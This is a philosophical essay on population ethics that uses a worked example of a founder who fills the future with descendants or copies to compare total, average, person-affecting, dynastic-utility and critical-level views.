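# Would a Future Filled with One Founder's Descendants Be Valuable?

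## What is being asked, and which futures are being compared?

Population ethics is the branch of moral philosophy that compares outcomes that differ in how many people exist, who they are, and how well their lives go. It applies to a case in which one person, the founder, gains control of vast resources and uses them to fill the future with the founder's descendants or copies, while other people's family lines end. Would such a future have any value apart from its value to the founder?

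In *Why might the future be good?*, the AI researcher Christiano (2013) imagined one person who wants to fill the universe with happy people and another who wants to fill it with copies of themselves. Christiano argued that the first person would also gather resources, or join with others to stop the copier, rather than just make people happy while the copier spread unchecked. So among planners who look far enough ahead, natural selection favours patience and gives selfish planners no special advantage. Christiano doesn't judge in this comparison how good the copier's universe would be, and the people in it might be happy.

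Some selfish wants keep growing with a person's budget, so a founder might still want a future filled with their descendants once they were rich enough to create it. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay from the research organisation Forethought, considers a world in which advanced AI has made the people in charge millions or billions of times richer than people are now. It takes seriously the argument that even someone with a weak wish to do good would end up spending mostly on that, because selfish wants are usually satisfied quickly (a tenth house adds little to nine). But a person could coherently value 2,000 identical blissful copies of themselves exactly twice as much as 1,000. Another might want ever more shrines to their own image, knowing that the shrines do nobody else any good.

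### Motive, value and wrong

People who react to the founder's plan often answer three questions at once: whether the founder is selfish, whether the resulting future is good, and whether the founder wrongs anyone in bringing it about. An answer to one of these questions doesn't necessarily settle the others.

A vain founder might want descendants only as a tribute to the founder's own greatness. If a thousand of them live happy lives, the vanity does not make those lives any less happy. A founder could also mean well, sincerely believe that the world needs more people like the founder, and bring about a thousand miserable lives. Similarly, one founder might settle an empty island, while another wrongs an island's inhabitants by taking it from them and stopping them from having children. Both islands could end up with the same number of people, equally well off.

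Impersonal value is how good an outcome is from no one's point of view in particular, and it doesn't depend on how strongly someone wants the outcome. If somebody wants 2,000 copies twice as much as 1,000, that doesn't show that 2,000 would be twice as good. However, Christiano thought that wanting people with some property to flourish is not so different from wanting people to flourish, as long as the property is random and has no moral significance. Being related to the founder looks like such a property. If it is, a clannish founder may do much of what an impartial one would do, although Christiano also held that resources spent with openly altruistic aims create many times more value.

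The value of an outcome doesn't settle what anyone may do, either. In *Population Ethics and Conflict-of-Value Imprecision* (2022), Arrhenius describes the main problem of the field as finding an adequate theory of the value of outcomes when the number of people, the quality of their lives and their identities may all vary. Arrhenius adds that any reasonable moral theory has to take these things into account in judging actions. A theory can do so and still give weight to rights, promises and a complaint from the people whose island it was.

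### Scoring an outcome

Welfare is how well a life goes for the one who lives it. Adding or averaging welfare requires a scale with a zero, and Arrhenius defines that zero using the parts of a life. A part is neutral if the life would have been just as good for the person without it. For a hedonist, who thinks only pleasure and pain matter to welfare, an experience that is neither pleasant nor painful would typically be neutral. A whole life has neutral welfare if it is as good for the person living it as a neutral part, and positive welfare if it is better than that. Zero then marks a life neither worth living nor worth avoiding. The definition also works if welfare consists in getting what one wants, or in having the things on some list of goods.

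On the total view, an outcome is better if the sum of welfare is greater. For *n* people with an average welfare of *q*, the sum is *n* × *q*, so one can raise it by making existing people better off or by adding people whose lives are worth living. *Population Ethics*, a chapter of an online textbook on utilitarianism, treats the two as equally good ways to improve the world.

On the average view, an outcome is better if welfare per person is higher. If no one else's welfare changes, adding a person with a good life improves the outcome only if that person's welfare is above the existing average.

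On a person-affecting view, an outcome can be better or worse only if it is better or worse for someone. Defenders commonly add that nobody is worse off for never having existed, so failing to create a happy person is bad for no one.

The three views differ on how a hundred people at welfare 10 compare with two hundred people at welfare 5. On the total view, the two outcomes are equally good, because each sums to 1,000. On the average view, the outcome with a hundred people is better. On a person-affecting view, the answer depends first on who these people are, and in particular on whether any of them exist in both outcomes.

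That request for names conflicts with a principle called anonymity. *The Saturation View* (Forethought, 2026) defines anonymity as the principle that two worlds are equally good if they contain the same number of value-bearers at each welfare level. A value-bearer is anything that can have a welfare level, usually a life, though some theorists count single experiences. According to the paper, almost all prominent views in population ethics include anonymity. The total and average views do, since applying them requires only a list of welfare levels without names.

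Suppose that a thousand people at welfare 10 all descend from one founder. A second outcome has a thousand people at welfare 10 from a hundred different families in their place, and everybody else's welfare is unchanged. If anonymity is true, the two outcomes are equally good, because their welfare levels are the same and ancestry doesn't count. Someone who still thinks the one-family outcome is worse can reject anonymity, argue that the welfare numbers would not really stay the same, or object to how the founder got there. That last objection concerns wrongs and doesn't bear on the impersonal value of the outcome.

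### Descendants, copies and closed lines

A descendant is a new person with the founder among their ancestors. If the founder has children in the ordinary way, each child also has the other parent's ancestry. If the children and grandchildren also have children with partners from outside the family, the founder soon makes up only a small part of each new descendant's ancestry.

The number of slots in a family tree doubles with each generation back: two parents, four grandparents, and about a million slots after twenty generations. This makes shared ancestors surprisingly recent. The statistician Joseph Chang proved in 1999 that in a population of *N* people who mate at random, the most recent ancestor shared by everyone lived close to log₂ *N* generations ago. Olson's *Research on Ancestry* gives 20 generations for a million people and 30 for a billion. Hawks, in *When did humankind's last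 common ancestor live?*, explains why. After log₂ *N* generations, each person's tree has as many slots as there were people alive. One generation further back it has 2*N* slots, then 4*N*, but there are still only *N* people to fill them. Different people's trees therefore soon overlap, and within a few generations someone appears in all of them.

The calculation also applies to the future. If today's eight billion people mated at random and the population stayed the same size for 33 generations, or roughly a thousand years, at least one person alive today would be an ancestor of everyone then alive.

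Real people do not mate at random. They have children with neighbours and with people who speak their language. In a 2004 paper in *Nature*, Douglas Rohde, Steve Olson and Joseph Chang accounted for this with computer models in which a small fraction of each generation moves away from its birthplace. By Hawks's account, this more than tripled the time back to a common ancestor, to between 3,000 and 4,000 years, which is still only 70 to 100 generations. A few migrants are enough to keep the common ancestor this recent, because each one brings a whole ancestry to the new place and their descendants spread it there.

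At a date somewhat further back, every person was an ancestor either of everyone alive today or of no one. Rohde's calculations put that date between 5300 and 2200 BC, as Scientific American reports in *Humans Are All More Closely Related Than We Commonly Think*. So a founder whose line lasts long enough in a mixing population becomes an ancestor of everyone. A future full of one founder's descendants would then be unremarkable, since it would be equally full of the descendants of everyone else whose line had survived.

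These dates come from models, and the modellers said that migration rates are very poorly known. Hawks thinks the rates they chose were probably too low, given later genetic evidence. Tasmania is the strongest case against constant mixing. The rising sea cut it off from Australia about 12,000 years ago, and there is no evidence that anyone crossed the strait until European ships came in the 1600s. British colonisation from 1803 brought disease, murder and displacement, and within a century every remaining descendant of the Aboriginal Tasmanians also had British or other outside ancestors. The sea had kept that population apart, and a founder who wants a line without outsiders would have to keep them out some other way, generation after generation.

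Sharing an ancestor is also a much weaker tie than resembling one. The DNA that a person has from any one ancestor halves, on average, with each generation, so a distant descendant in a mixing population is nothing like a copy. William the Conqueror lived perhaps 33 generations ago, and halving the genome's 3,200 million base pairs, or letters of genetic code, 33 times leaves about 0.4. *Genes and queens* (2011) accordingly puts his expected legacy to a descendant today at less than one base pair.

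The founder's share of DNA halves with each generation because new partners keep arriving from outside. In a closed line, the founder has children with a few partners and all later generations have children only with one another, so the halving stops after the first generation. The founder's children each get half of their DNA from the founder. When two descendants who are each half founder have a child, that child is also half founder on average, and this continues for as long as the line stays closed. The line also keeps the ancestry of the founder's partners, but includes no one else's.

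Copying requires no partners. A copy is a person made to match the founder, or some other template, in body or mind. Two copies can still lead very different lives, as identical twins do, but an identical copy also has the same experiences. In *Replication Ethics*, Kent (2017) asks whether a thousand repetitions of the same conscious life are worth a thousand times as much as one, or only about as much as one. Even with copying, older family lines continue through the founder, who has the same ancient ancestors as the people whose lines are ending. Only descent from the other people alive at the time stops.

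### The four futures

Suppose 100 people exist, the founder and 99 others, and the founder controls enough resources for 1,000 later lives. The founder could use those resources in four ways.

| Future | Who comes later | Founder's welfare | Welfare of each of the 99 others | Welfare of each later person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monument | No one | 100 | 4 | – |
| Descendants | 1,000 varied descendants of the founder, in a closed line | 20 | 4 | 10 |
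| Copies | 1,000 identical copies | 20 | 4 | 12 |
| Many Families | 1,000 people from all the family lines | 8 | 8 | 10 |

In Monument the founder spends everything on personal glory and comfort, including shrines, and no later generation follows. In Descendants and Copies most of the resources go to the later people. In Many Families the founder shares with the other 99 now and with their children afterwards. The later people there may well include many descendants of the founder, because family lines mix quickly, though the founder's line would be one of many. The number of generations back to a common ancestor is roughly log₂ *N*, which is a little under seven for a community of 100. If the thousand later people came in ten generations of a hundred, someone from the original hundred would therefore probably be an ancestor of everyone in the last generation, although in so small a group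 luck can shift the date by a few generations.

The numbers are stipulated, and nobody has measured what it would be like to be one of a thousand identical copies. The 12 represents one advantage that copying might have, which is that whoever does it can pick the best life available and repeat it. It is not a prediction that copies would be happier than children. The founder's own figure includes any satisfaction the founder gets from the plan. Every life in the table is above zero, so even the 99 lives at welfare 4 are worth living.

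Some of the futures being compared differ in more than one way. Descendants and Many Families have the same number of later people, equally well off, but the 99 are twice as well off in Many Families, so someone might prefer it for reasons unrelated to ancestry. A test of ancestry alone would hold the welfare of the original hundred fixed and change only whose children come later. Copies differs from Descendants both in the sameness of the lives and in those two extra points of welfare.

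The table also leaves out how the founder got the resources and why the 99 have no line of their own in three of the four futures. They may not have wanted children, they may not have been able to afford them, or the founder may have prevented them from having any. The welfare figures could be the same in each case.

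## Is it selfish to spend resources on one's own descendants?

People may call a founder selfish for any of three motives. The first is self-interest, or caring mostly about how well one's own life goes. The second is partiality to kin, which is extra concern for how well relatives' lives go. The third is wanting more of the world to carry one's face, genes or name, which needn't involve concern for anyone's welfare, including one's own.

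Broad (1971), a Cambridge philosopher who argued against the theory that all motives are selfish, distinguished three kinds of desire. Roughly, a self-confined desire is one a hermit could have, such as wanting a headache to stop. Wanting admiration or obedience from others is self-centred. A mother's wish for her daughter to be happy is other-regarding, because it is about the daughter's life, but self-referential, because she wouldn't feel it so strongly about somebody else's daughter. *Self and others* (1971) describes common-sense morality as typically a self-referential altruism of this kind. The rival view, which Broad called Ethical Neutralism, holds that no one's good is objectively more important than anyone else's, and that everyone has a duty to aim at the greatest total good.

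If a parent saving for a child would keep saving after learning that the parent would die before the child spent any of the money, self-interest doesn't explain the saving. Self-interest could explain part of it if the parent hopes for care in old age. A parent who would disinherit the child for changing surnames also cares about the name. Most parents probably have some of each motive.

A sperm donor who wants hundreds of children he will never meet can't expect company or care from them. He may enjoy thinking about them, but that is because he already wanted them, so it doesn't show that he wanted them for the enjoyment. One could test whether he is partial to them by offering him a choice between three hundred children with hard lives and two hundred with good ones. If he takes the three hundred, he wants his genes to spread and doesn't much care what happens to the people who carry them.

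It is harder to say whether a founder who wants copies of themselves is being selfish. If the founder sees each copy as a continuation of their own life, they want copies for the same reason other people want more years, which is self-interest. If they see the copies as other people who resemble them, they may be partial to those people or may only want the resemblance repeated, and the donor's choice would help show which. Philosophers have no agreed rule for such cases. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many accounts of self-interest count only the satisfaction of self-regarding desires, and outside the clear examples it is controversial what makes a desire self-regarding.

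In the running example, a founder with ordinary self-interest would choose Monument. The founder's welfare is 100 in Monument but only 20 in Descendants or Copies, even counting any satisfaction from the plan. So a founder who chooses Descendants gives up 80 points of welfare for the sake of something else.

### Is having children a form of consumption?

One could reply that the founder is still just buying what they like. Young (2001), in *Overconsumption and Procreation*, defended a general version of this thought, aimed at environmentalists who condemn lavish consumption but see nothing wrong with having children. The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

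1. Consuming much more than the average American is wrong, or at least bad.
2. A couple who have two children do about as much environmental damage as a childless couple who consume two and a half times the average.
3. Both couples choose freely, both foresee the damage without intending it, and they often have the same motives.
4. No other difference between the two choices matters morally.
5. So anyone who condemns the childless couple's consumption must also condemn having two children.

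Young supports the second premise by comparing the consumption of two couples. The Greens are childless, in their early thirties, and have about fifty years left each, which makes 100 person-years of average American consumption. The Grays are the same except that they have two children, who will each live for eighty years. The children add 160 person-years, for a total of 260, so the Greens would have to consume about two and a half times as much as they do now to match the Grays. Young calls this estimate conservative because it assumes no grandchildren. If each Gray child had two children, the total would be 580.

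The argument requires only that we judge both couples the same way, so one could accept it and approve of both. Young instead condemns both, and concludes that it is wrong for most affluent households to have even one child.

Young points out that people have children to continue their genetic line, to gain an illusory sense of immortality, to revive a marriage or to avoid loneliness in old age. Lavish consumers, meanwhile, can be generous. The Greens, for example, might buy six jacuzzis for their guests. Mariana (2014), in *Overconsumption, Procreation, and Morality*, replied that such examples don't address the objection that having children is a less selfish kind of activity than overconsumption. That could be true even if many parents have selfish reasons and some consumers don't. Young also argues that motives don't matter much. If two fishermen both break the catch limit and one gives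 some of the extra money to charity, the charitable one still does wrong. Mariana notes that this weakens Young's own case, since its third premise relies partly on similar motives.

The fourth premise is the most doubtful, because a child, unlike a yacht, has a life of its own. Mariana objects that if only motives and environmental effects matter, creating a person is morally no different from buying a couple of private jets that use the same resources. Young anticipated this objection and answered that it depends on what gives a life its value. If other species matter as much as humans do, then adding humans to a crowded planet destroys value elsewhere. If the capacity for pleasure and pain is what matters, then the people and animals that the new person makes worse off also count. A theory on which only humans have inherent value would support the objection, but Young thinks nobody has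 found a property that most humans have and all other animals lack.

These answers show that the losses from having a child may outweigh the value of the child's life. They don't show that the life has no value, which a full analogy with a yacht would require. Young asks whether children will experience or create more joy than sorrow when he discusses whether parenthood produces more happiness than consumption, and a yacht experiences neither. The answers also depend on crowding, which is absent from the running example. The 99 others are at welfare 4 in both Monument and Descendants, so the founder's choice between the two doesn't make them worse off. The difference is that in Descendants a thousand people have lives they have reason to be glad of.

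Parents can also defend themselves by saying that raising a child is a relationship that no amount of consumption could replace. The donor who never meets his children can't say this, and neither can a founder whose descendants mostly live centuries later. Whether parents may claim more than an equal share of scarce resources is a question of fairness, separate from whether they are selfish.

### A dynasty's utility function

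According to Schoonbroodt and Tertilt (2012), most economic models of fertility treat children as a consumption good, as people whose utility their parents care about, or as both. In a pure consumption model, a child adds to the parent's utility much as a car would, and the parent gains nothing if the child's life goes better. In a model with altruism, the parent's utility depends partly on the child's.

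The altruistic model of Barro and Becker (1989), in *Fertility Choice in a Model of Economic Growth*, has parents choose how many children to have along with how much to consume and how much to pass on. The head of the family ranks possible futures by

U = Σ αⁱ · Nᵢ^(1−ε) · v(cᵢ)

where the sum runs over the generations i = 0, 1, 2 and so on, starting with the founder.

- cᵢ is consumption per person in generation i, and v(cᵢ) is the welfare that one person gets from it.
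- Nᵢ is the number of the founder's descendants in generation i. N₀ is 1, the founder.
- α is the weight that the founder gives to each generation relative to the one before. If α is 0.5, children count half as much as the founder and grandchildren a quarter.
- ε measures how quickly the founder's concern for each descendant falls as their number grows. The term Nᵢ^(1−ε) equals Nᵢ people with a weight of Nᵢ^(−ε) each. If ε is 0.5, each of four children gets a weight of one half, so the four together count as two.

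If α = 1 and ε = 0, both kinds of discounting disappear and the formula becomes U = Σ Nᵢ · v(cᵢ). Here the founder adds up the welfare of every member of the family, with equal weight for each. This is the total view's sum restricted to one family, as long as v uses the same zero as the welfare scale, so that a neutral life adds nothing. (Economists normally keep α below 1, partly because the sum over endless generations might otherwise be infinite.)

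The running example is a two-generation case if all the later people live at the same time. In Descendants, the founder has welfare 20 and the next generation has 1,000 people at welfare 10, so U = 20 + α · 1,000^(1−ε) · 10. In Monument, U is 100.

| α | ε | U for Descendants | U for Monument | The founder prefers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10,020 | 100 | Descendants |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 178 | 100 | Descendants |
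| 0.5 | 0.75 | 48 | 100 | Monument |
| 1 | 1 | 30 | 100 | Monument |

A founder who counts a child for half as much as themselves (α = 0.5), and cares less about each child the more there are, can still give up most of their own welfare for a thousand descendants. At that α, the founder switches to preferring Monument when ε, which sets how quickly concern for each child falls as the number of children grows, passes about 0.6.

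The last row, where ε = 1, is close to an average view, since the number of people in a generation no longer matters. But the founder adds the second generation's average welfare, 10, to their own 20 for a total of 30, whereas a single average over all 1,001 members of the family would be about 10. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025), an economics paper about extinction risk, varies the same feature with a parameter θ that works like 1 − ε. At θ = 1 a dynasty cares about total utility, and at θ = 0 it cares only about average utility in each period. Any θ below 1 makes a growing dynasty discount the future at a higher rate, because each person in a large later generation counts for less. The effect is reversed for a shrinking dynasty.

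The founder's welfare in Descendants is still 20, even though U is 10,020, because U measures what the founder wants rather than how well their life goes.

U also does not measure impersonal value, because it omits the other 99 people. Suppose that in Many Families the thousand later people are children of the original hundred, with two parents for each child and equal numbers of children for everyone, so the founder has twenty. With α = 1 and ε = 0, U is 8 + 20 × 10 = 208 for Many Families and 10,020 for Descendants, though both futures have a thousand later people at welfare 10. The founder's lower welfare in Many Families accounts for only 12 of the 9,812 difference. The other 9,800 is the welfare of the 980 children whom U leaves out because they are not the founder's.

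### Wants that do not level off

Forethought gives the example of someone who wants 2,000 blissful copies exactly twice as much as 1,000, which fits the same formula with ε = 0. If ε were 0.5, doubling the number of copies would make the outcome only about 1.4 times as attractive. The essay lists other self-interested desires that may never level off, such as wanting 2,000 years of bliss instead of 1,000, or wanting to own galaxies as a collector owns stamps. Some people also want more of something than their rival has, such as larger art installations. Two people who both want this can't both be satisfied, however rich they become.

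A founder's wish for more copies could take up most of a very large budget if it never levels off. Suppose spending x on personal comfort gives a founder satisfaction of 1,000 · ln(x), each unit spent on copies adds 2, and each unit spent on helping strangers adds 1. Another unit spent on comfort adds 1,000/x, which falls below 2 once x passes 500. The founder therefore spends 500 on comfort and everything else on copies, whether the budget is a thousand or a billion. Strangers get nothing, even though the founder wants to help them and that wish doesn't level off either. If the wish for copies levelled off like the wish for comfort, a founder with a billion would spend 1,000 on comfort, 1,000 on copies, and the rest on strangers.

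Whether great wealth makes people generous depends on what they most want to do with additional money once they are already very rich. Forethought accepts that abundance will probably raise the share of resources that people spend altruistically, but doubts that altruism will account for most of their spending. It notes that today's billionaires hold around $16 trillion, which would yield $800 billion a year at a 5% return, and that they give away around $50 billion a year, or about 6% of that income. This is weak evidence about a founder, since much of today's billionaire wealth is in companies that the owners want to control, and nobody can yet buy copies of themselves. But it suggests that people can become extremely rich without running out of non-altruistic uses for their money.

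### When everyone favours their own

Partiality to kin is much more respectable than a wish for copies of oneself, and most people think parents ought to have it. But it can defeat its own purpose when many people act on it, as Parfit showed in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) with cases called Parent's Dilemmas. In one, two parents who can't communicate each choose between benefiting their own child and benefiting the other's child somewhat more.

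Suppose each parent can give either 5 units of benefit to their own child or 8 to the other parent's child. Whatever the other parent does, each parent's child gets 5 more if that parent favours it. But if both parents favour their own child, each child gets 5 instead of the 8 they would have got if both parents had helped the other's child. According to common-sense morality, both parents should favour their own child, yet doing so leaves both children worse off by the standards of that same morality.

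The dilemma has the same structure as the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two self-interested people each do what is best for themselves and both end up worse off. Parfit thinks the problem comes from giving priority to anyone in particular, whether oneself or one's children.

Parfit thought that cases with only two parents would be rare but that cases with many were common. A poor fisherman can feed his own children better by catching more, but if every fisherman does this, the stocks collapse and all the children go hungry. A community of a hundred parents could face a similar problem. Suppose each has one child and one unit of resources, which they can either spend on that child or put into a common project that triples it and spreads the benefit equally over all hundred children. A parent who contributes gives their own child only 0.03, yet each child gets 3 if every parent contributes and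 only 1 if none do.

Parfit proposed that in such cases each parent ought to contribute if they believe enough others will. "Enough" means the smallest number at which the contributors' own children do better than if nobody had contributed. In this community it is 34, since 34 contributions give each child 1.02 units. Even then, each contributor could do better for their own child by keeping their unit while the others contribute, so Parfit thought there has to be a moral requirement to contribute, because parents' love alone wouldn't lead them to do it.

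In an extreme case, two strangers each have four children in mortal danger, and each can save either one of their own or three of the other's. If both save their own because they love them more, they will save two children between them when they could have saved six. Parfit still thought it better on the whole for parents to have such love, because they could have it and still contribute to most public goods. But he thought governments ought to be able to set aside priority for their own citizens when this would be better for the citizens of every country.

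The argument applies well to a race between would-be founders. If each of a hundred people spends heavily on securing the future for their own line, by hoarding or fighting, every line may end up with less than if they had shared. But the argument is weak against a founder who has already won, because that founder doesn't depend on anyone else's restraint and gets what they want by favoring their own line. Any objection to this founder's partiality has to appeal to what the other 99 lose.

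### What a selfish motive predicts

The motive can still affect how good the future is, through the choices it leads to. *Why might the future be good?* observes that people who care especially about their family or nation are usually sensitive to fairness, and rarely want to take a large share of civilisation's resources for themselves. It adds that self-interest is unlikely to lead people to create as many new people as they could, or to make sure that each new generation has what it needs to be happy. The paper treats both the number of people and how well they live as large sources of value. The founder in Descendants is unusual in taking nearly everything, but has at least avoided the problem of creating too few people by creating a thousand.

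Whether the founder is selfish in other ways depends on whether they want their descendants to have good lives, as measured by v(cᵢ). Suppose the resources for 1,000 descendants at welfare 10 could instead support 3,000 at welfare −1, whose lives are worth avoiding. A founder with Barro–Becker preferences, α = 1 and ε = 0 would reject the larger family because the descendants would contribute −3,000 to the founder's utility instead of 10,000. A founder who only wants as many people as possible to carry their genes or their face would choose the larger family. Both founders favor their own line and exclude everyone else's. If the larger family were not possible, they might create the same 1,000 people, equally well off.

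## What follows if value is the total or the average of welfare?

Unlike the founder's own utility U, the total view counts the other 99 people and their children exactly as much as the founder's line. It gives the four futures these totals:

| Future | The original hundred | The later people | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monument | 496 | – | 496 |
| Descendants | 416 | 10,000 | 10,416 |
| Copies | 416 | 12,000 | 12,416 |
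| Many Families | 800 | 10,000 | 10,800 |

Copies comes first because its later people have welfare 12 instead of 10. This ranking assumes each identical copy counts as a separate life, which some philosophers deny. Monument comes last by a long way because one very happy founder adds little welfare compared with a thousand good lives.

Because of anonymity, ancestry does not affect the totals. If a thousand children from other families replaced the founder's thousand descendants and had the same welfare, they would also contribute 10,000.

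The 384-point gap between Descendants and Many Families therefore comes entirely from the original hundred. When the founder shares, each of the 99 others gains 4 points, or 396 in total, and the founder loses 12.

On the total view, a founder who hoards for the sake of descendants does nearly as much good as one who shares. Many Families is better than Monument by 10,304, and Descendants is better than Monument by 9,920, or about 96% as much. The founder could close the gap by adding another 39 descendants at welfare 10 and leaving the 99 as they are. Many people will find that hard to accept, perhaps partly because they think the founder wrongs the 99 by not sharing.

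### A founder who maximises headcount

On the total view, enough additional lives worth living can make up for any loss in quality of life. Suppose the founder wants as many descendants as possible and can stretch the resources to 200,000 of them at welfare 0.1, just above zero. Adding their welfare to that of the original hundred gives 20,416, almost twice the total for Descendants and far above that for Copies. Parfit used the name Repugnant Conclusion for the general result that, for any population of people with excellent lives, some larger population would be better even though everyone in it had a life barely worth living. Arrhenius borrows Parfit's picture of such a life, spent eating potatoes and listening to Muzak.

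The Repugnant Conclusion is about imaginable populations, and a founder with a fixed budget may have no reason to aim for a very large one. Suppose the founder has 10,000 units of resources for later people. Each person needs 5 units to reach zero welfare, and every further unit adds 2 points. A thousand descendants would get 10 units each and have a welfare of 10, for a total of 10,000. If the founder had 1,900 descendants instead, each would have a welfare of about 0.5, and the total would fall to 1,000. In this example, a founder who wanted the largest total would have fewer descendants, as long as extra resources kept adding welfare at that rate.

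It is also unclear how much average welfare a large population has to give up. *Cosmic NIMBYs and the Repugnant Conclusion*, an online essay about people who want to keep the future small for their own comfort, points out that a bigger world may have better art, faster science and more kinds of life to choose from. Digital people might also choose tastes that take few resources to satisfy. The essay suggests that the Repugnant Conclusion seems so bad because we imagine ourselves as members of the small utopia who are about to lose it. This might explain some of the reaction, but a person who would live in neither world can still prefer the smaller one.

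Arrhenius derives the same conclusion from a weaker premise than the total view. This premise, Quantity, is that a large enough increase in numbers can make up for any slight drop in everyone's welfare. If we start with 1,000 people at welfare 10, then by Quantity some larger population at 9.9 is better, some still larger one at 9.8 is better than that, and so on. After 99 steps everyone is at 0.1. If "better than" is transitive, this last population is better than the first.

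The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion* gives another argument for that conclusion. Suppose we add 1,000 people at welfare 4 to a population of 1,000 at welfare 10, without affecting the existing people. This doesn't seem to make things worse, since the new people have lives worth living. Suppose we then bring everyone to 7.1, slightly above the new average of 7. That seems better, because both average welfare and equality have gone up. So 2,000 people at 7.1 are better than 1,000 at 10, provided we can always rank such populations. Repeating the two steps leads to the conclusion that an enormous population with lives barely worth living is better still.

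Anyone who wants to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion has to reject a step like these, and each one looks plausible. Impossibility theorems by Arrhenius and others show that no theory can avoid the conclusion, or something worse, while meeting a short list of conditions that nearly everyone accepts. Budolfson and Spears (2022), in *Does the Repugnant Conclusion Have Important Implications for Axiology*, likewise start from the proven result that no theory can avoid it without giving up some plausible condition.

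In his late work, Parfit proposed rejecting Quantity. He thought that two populations could be "imprecisely equally good" when one has more people and the other has more of the best things in life, just as Bach and Einstein may be roughly but not exactly equal in genius. This relation isn't transitive, so a chain of small changes, none of them for the worse, can lead to a much worse population. On this proposal, a founder who gives up art, science and deep friendships to have more descendants may create a worse future even though its total welfare is higher. Arrhenius doubts that this covers every case, because the lives at the end of the chain could contain just as many of the best things as the lives at the start, but far more pain.

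### Averaging over everyone who ever lives

Averaging rules out the founder's crowd more simply, since people at 0.1 have a lower average than people at 10. But the standard average view counts everyone who ever lives, including the dead. Suppose 10,000 people lived before the founder's time. The average welfare of the whole population is then as follows.

| Future | If past people averaged 5 | If past people averaged 11 |
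|---|---|---|
| Monument | 5.00 | 10.94 |
| Descendants | 5.44 | 10.85 |
| Copies | 5.62 | 11.03 |
| Many Families | 5.48 | 10.88 |

If the past average is 5, the ranking is the same as on the total view. If it is 11, Monument beats both Descendants and Many Families, so it is better for the founder to build shrines and have no one come afterwards than for a thousand people to live at welfare 10. Copies still comes first, because 12 is above 11. The ranking changes even though the founder, the 99 and the later people each have the same welfare in both columns. Monument overtakes Descendants once the past average passes about 9.97.

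Sider (1991), in *Might Theory X Be a Theory of Diminishing Marginal Value?*, discusses a case of Parfit's about two founders. Adam and Eve, the only people in existence, each have a welfare of 100 and could create a hundred people with a welfare of 99. On the average view, doing so would make the world worse because the average would drop to about 99, even though the new people would have wonderful lives and Adam and Eve would lose nothing.

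The average view can also favour adding miserable people over adding happy ones, which philosophers call the Sadistic Conclusion. Greaves explains in *Population axiology* that a large group with good but below-average lives can lower the average more than a small group with bad lives. If average welfare in the past was 11, the founder's thousand descendants at welfare 10 bring the overall average down to 10.848. If the founder instead created 70 people with bad lives, at welfare −1, and everyone else's welfare were the same, the average would be 10.850, so this outcome is better on the average view.

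### Should the ancient dead affect the verdict?

If archaeologists discovered that past people had an average welfare of 11 rather than 5, an averagist would have to change their mind about whether the founder's descendants improve the world. McMahan raised this objection in 1981, and Parfit gave the objection its usual form, in which research in Egyptology bears on whether to have a child today. Sider describes a hermit who never meets anyone. On the average view, creating the hermit could be wrong if the ancient Egyptians lived very well and right if they lived terribly.

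The founder's case may look less absurd than the hermit's, because someone could think that a civilisation should end at its height and that a thousand people at 10 would be a decline from 11. But that view concerns the course of history, and the average does not depend on the order of events. Ten thousand people at 11 on a distant planet, who had no contact with the founder's community, would have the same effect on the average.

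Grill (2023), in *The Sum of Averages*, tries to keep averaging without letting the welfare of the ancient Egyptians affect the value of adding a life now. Grill takes the average lifetime welfare of the people born in each period and adds up the averages, so whether a new life raises or lowers its own period's average doesn't depend on people born in other periods. The motive is that the number of future people doesn't seem important to many people, as long as there are enough for rich and varied lives and the population continues. Grill finds it implausible that the value of helping someone alive now should fall because there are more people than we thought, but is less troubled by the same implication for people who will be born in 2207.

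Taking a generation as the period, and treating the thousand later people as one generation, the four futures add the following to whatever the past contributed:

- Monument: 4.96
- Descendants: 4.16 + 10 = 14.16
- Copies: 4.16 + 12 = 16.16
- Many Families: 8 + 10 = 18

Many Families comes first here because a rise in the average welfare of the hundred counts as much as an equal rise in the average welfare of the thousand. But the result depends on when people live. If the same thousand people lived in ten generations of a hundred, Copies would score 124.16 and Many Families 108.

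Tarsney, Geruso and Spears (2023), in *Egyptians, Aliens, and Okies*, reply that the problem remains in another form on Grill's view. An ancient Mesoamerican deciding whether to have a child would still have to consider the welfare of Egyptians born at the same time, across an ocean that neither people could cross. If animals count, a couple might have reason to avoid having a baby in a year when cicadas hatch. They also show that on Grill's view an outcome can be better even though everyone is worse off. Suppose two people with welfare 10 and 6 are born in the first period and one person with welfare 2 is born in the second. The averages are 8 and 2, which sum to 10. If the person at 6 is instead born in the second period and everyone loses one point, the first period has one person at 9 and the second has two people at 5 and 1. The averages are then 9 and 3, which sum to 12. This seems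 decisive against any rule on which generations matter rather than people.

Tarsney and colleagues don't think every kind of dependence on other people is absurd. Someone who cares about equality within a community might reasonably object to creating a person who would be much worse off than their neighbours. This objection would be relevant to Descendants, where the 99 have a welfare of 4 and live alongside a founder at 20, but not to the Egyptians, who aren't part of that community.

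An averagist could also count only people whom present choices can still affect. Without the 10,000 past people, Monument averages 4.96 and Descendants 9.47, so the founder's line is again an improvement. Tarsney and Thomas (2024), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, object that this replaces the aim of making the world better with the aim of making one's own part of it better. It can also lead people with identical values to work against each other. In their example, an early agent must create either one person at welfare 0 who lives soon or one at −1 who lives later. A later agent, who would not count the person at 0, must then create either three people at 5 or one at 6.

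If the early agent chooses the person at 0, the later agent has no one else to count and picks the one person at 6. The early agent counts both people and gets an average of 3. If the early agent instead creates the person at −1, the later agent will add three people at 5 to raise the average, which comes to 3.5. The early agent therefore creates the person at −1, because 3.5 is higher than 3. Both agents would have preferred the person at 0 followed by three people at 5, which averages 3.75 for the early agent and 5 for the later one.

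The remaining option is to accept the dependence. *A Defence of Average Utilitarianism* (2015) is one of the few published works that defend averaging. Tarsney and Thomas remark that philosophers often discuss the view but rarely endorse it.

### Setting a critical level

One can block the founder's crowd without averaging by making new lives pass a higher test. On a critical-level view, each person contributes their welfare minus a fixed amount, the critical level, so a life improves the world only if it is above that level. The value of an outcome with *n* people is the total welfare minus *n* times the critical level. Past people contribute the same to every option, so they can't affect the ranking. For the original hundred and the later people, the scores are:

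| Future | Critical level 5 | Critical level 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Monument | −4 | −604 |
| Descendants | 4,916 | −1,684 |
| Copies | 6,916 | 316 |
| Many Families | 5,300 | −1,300 |

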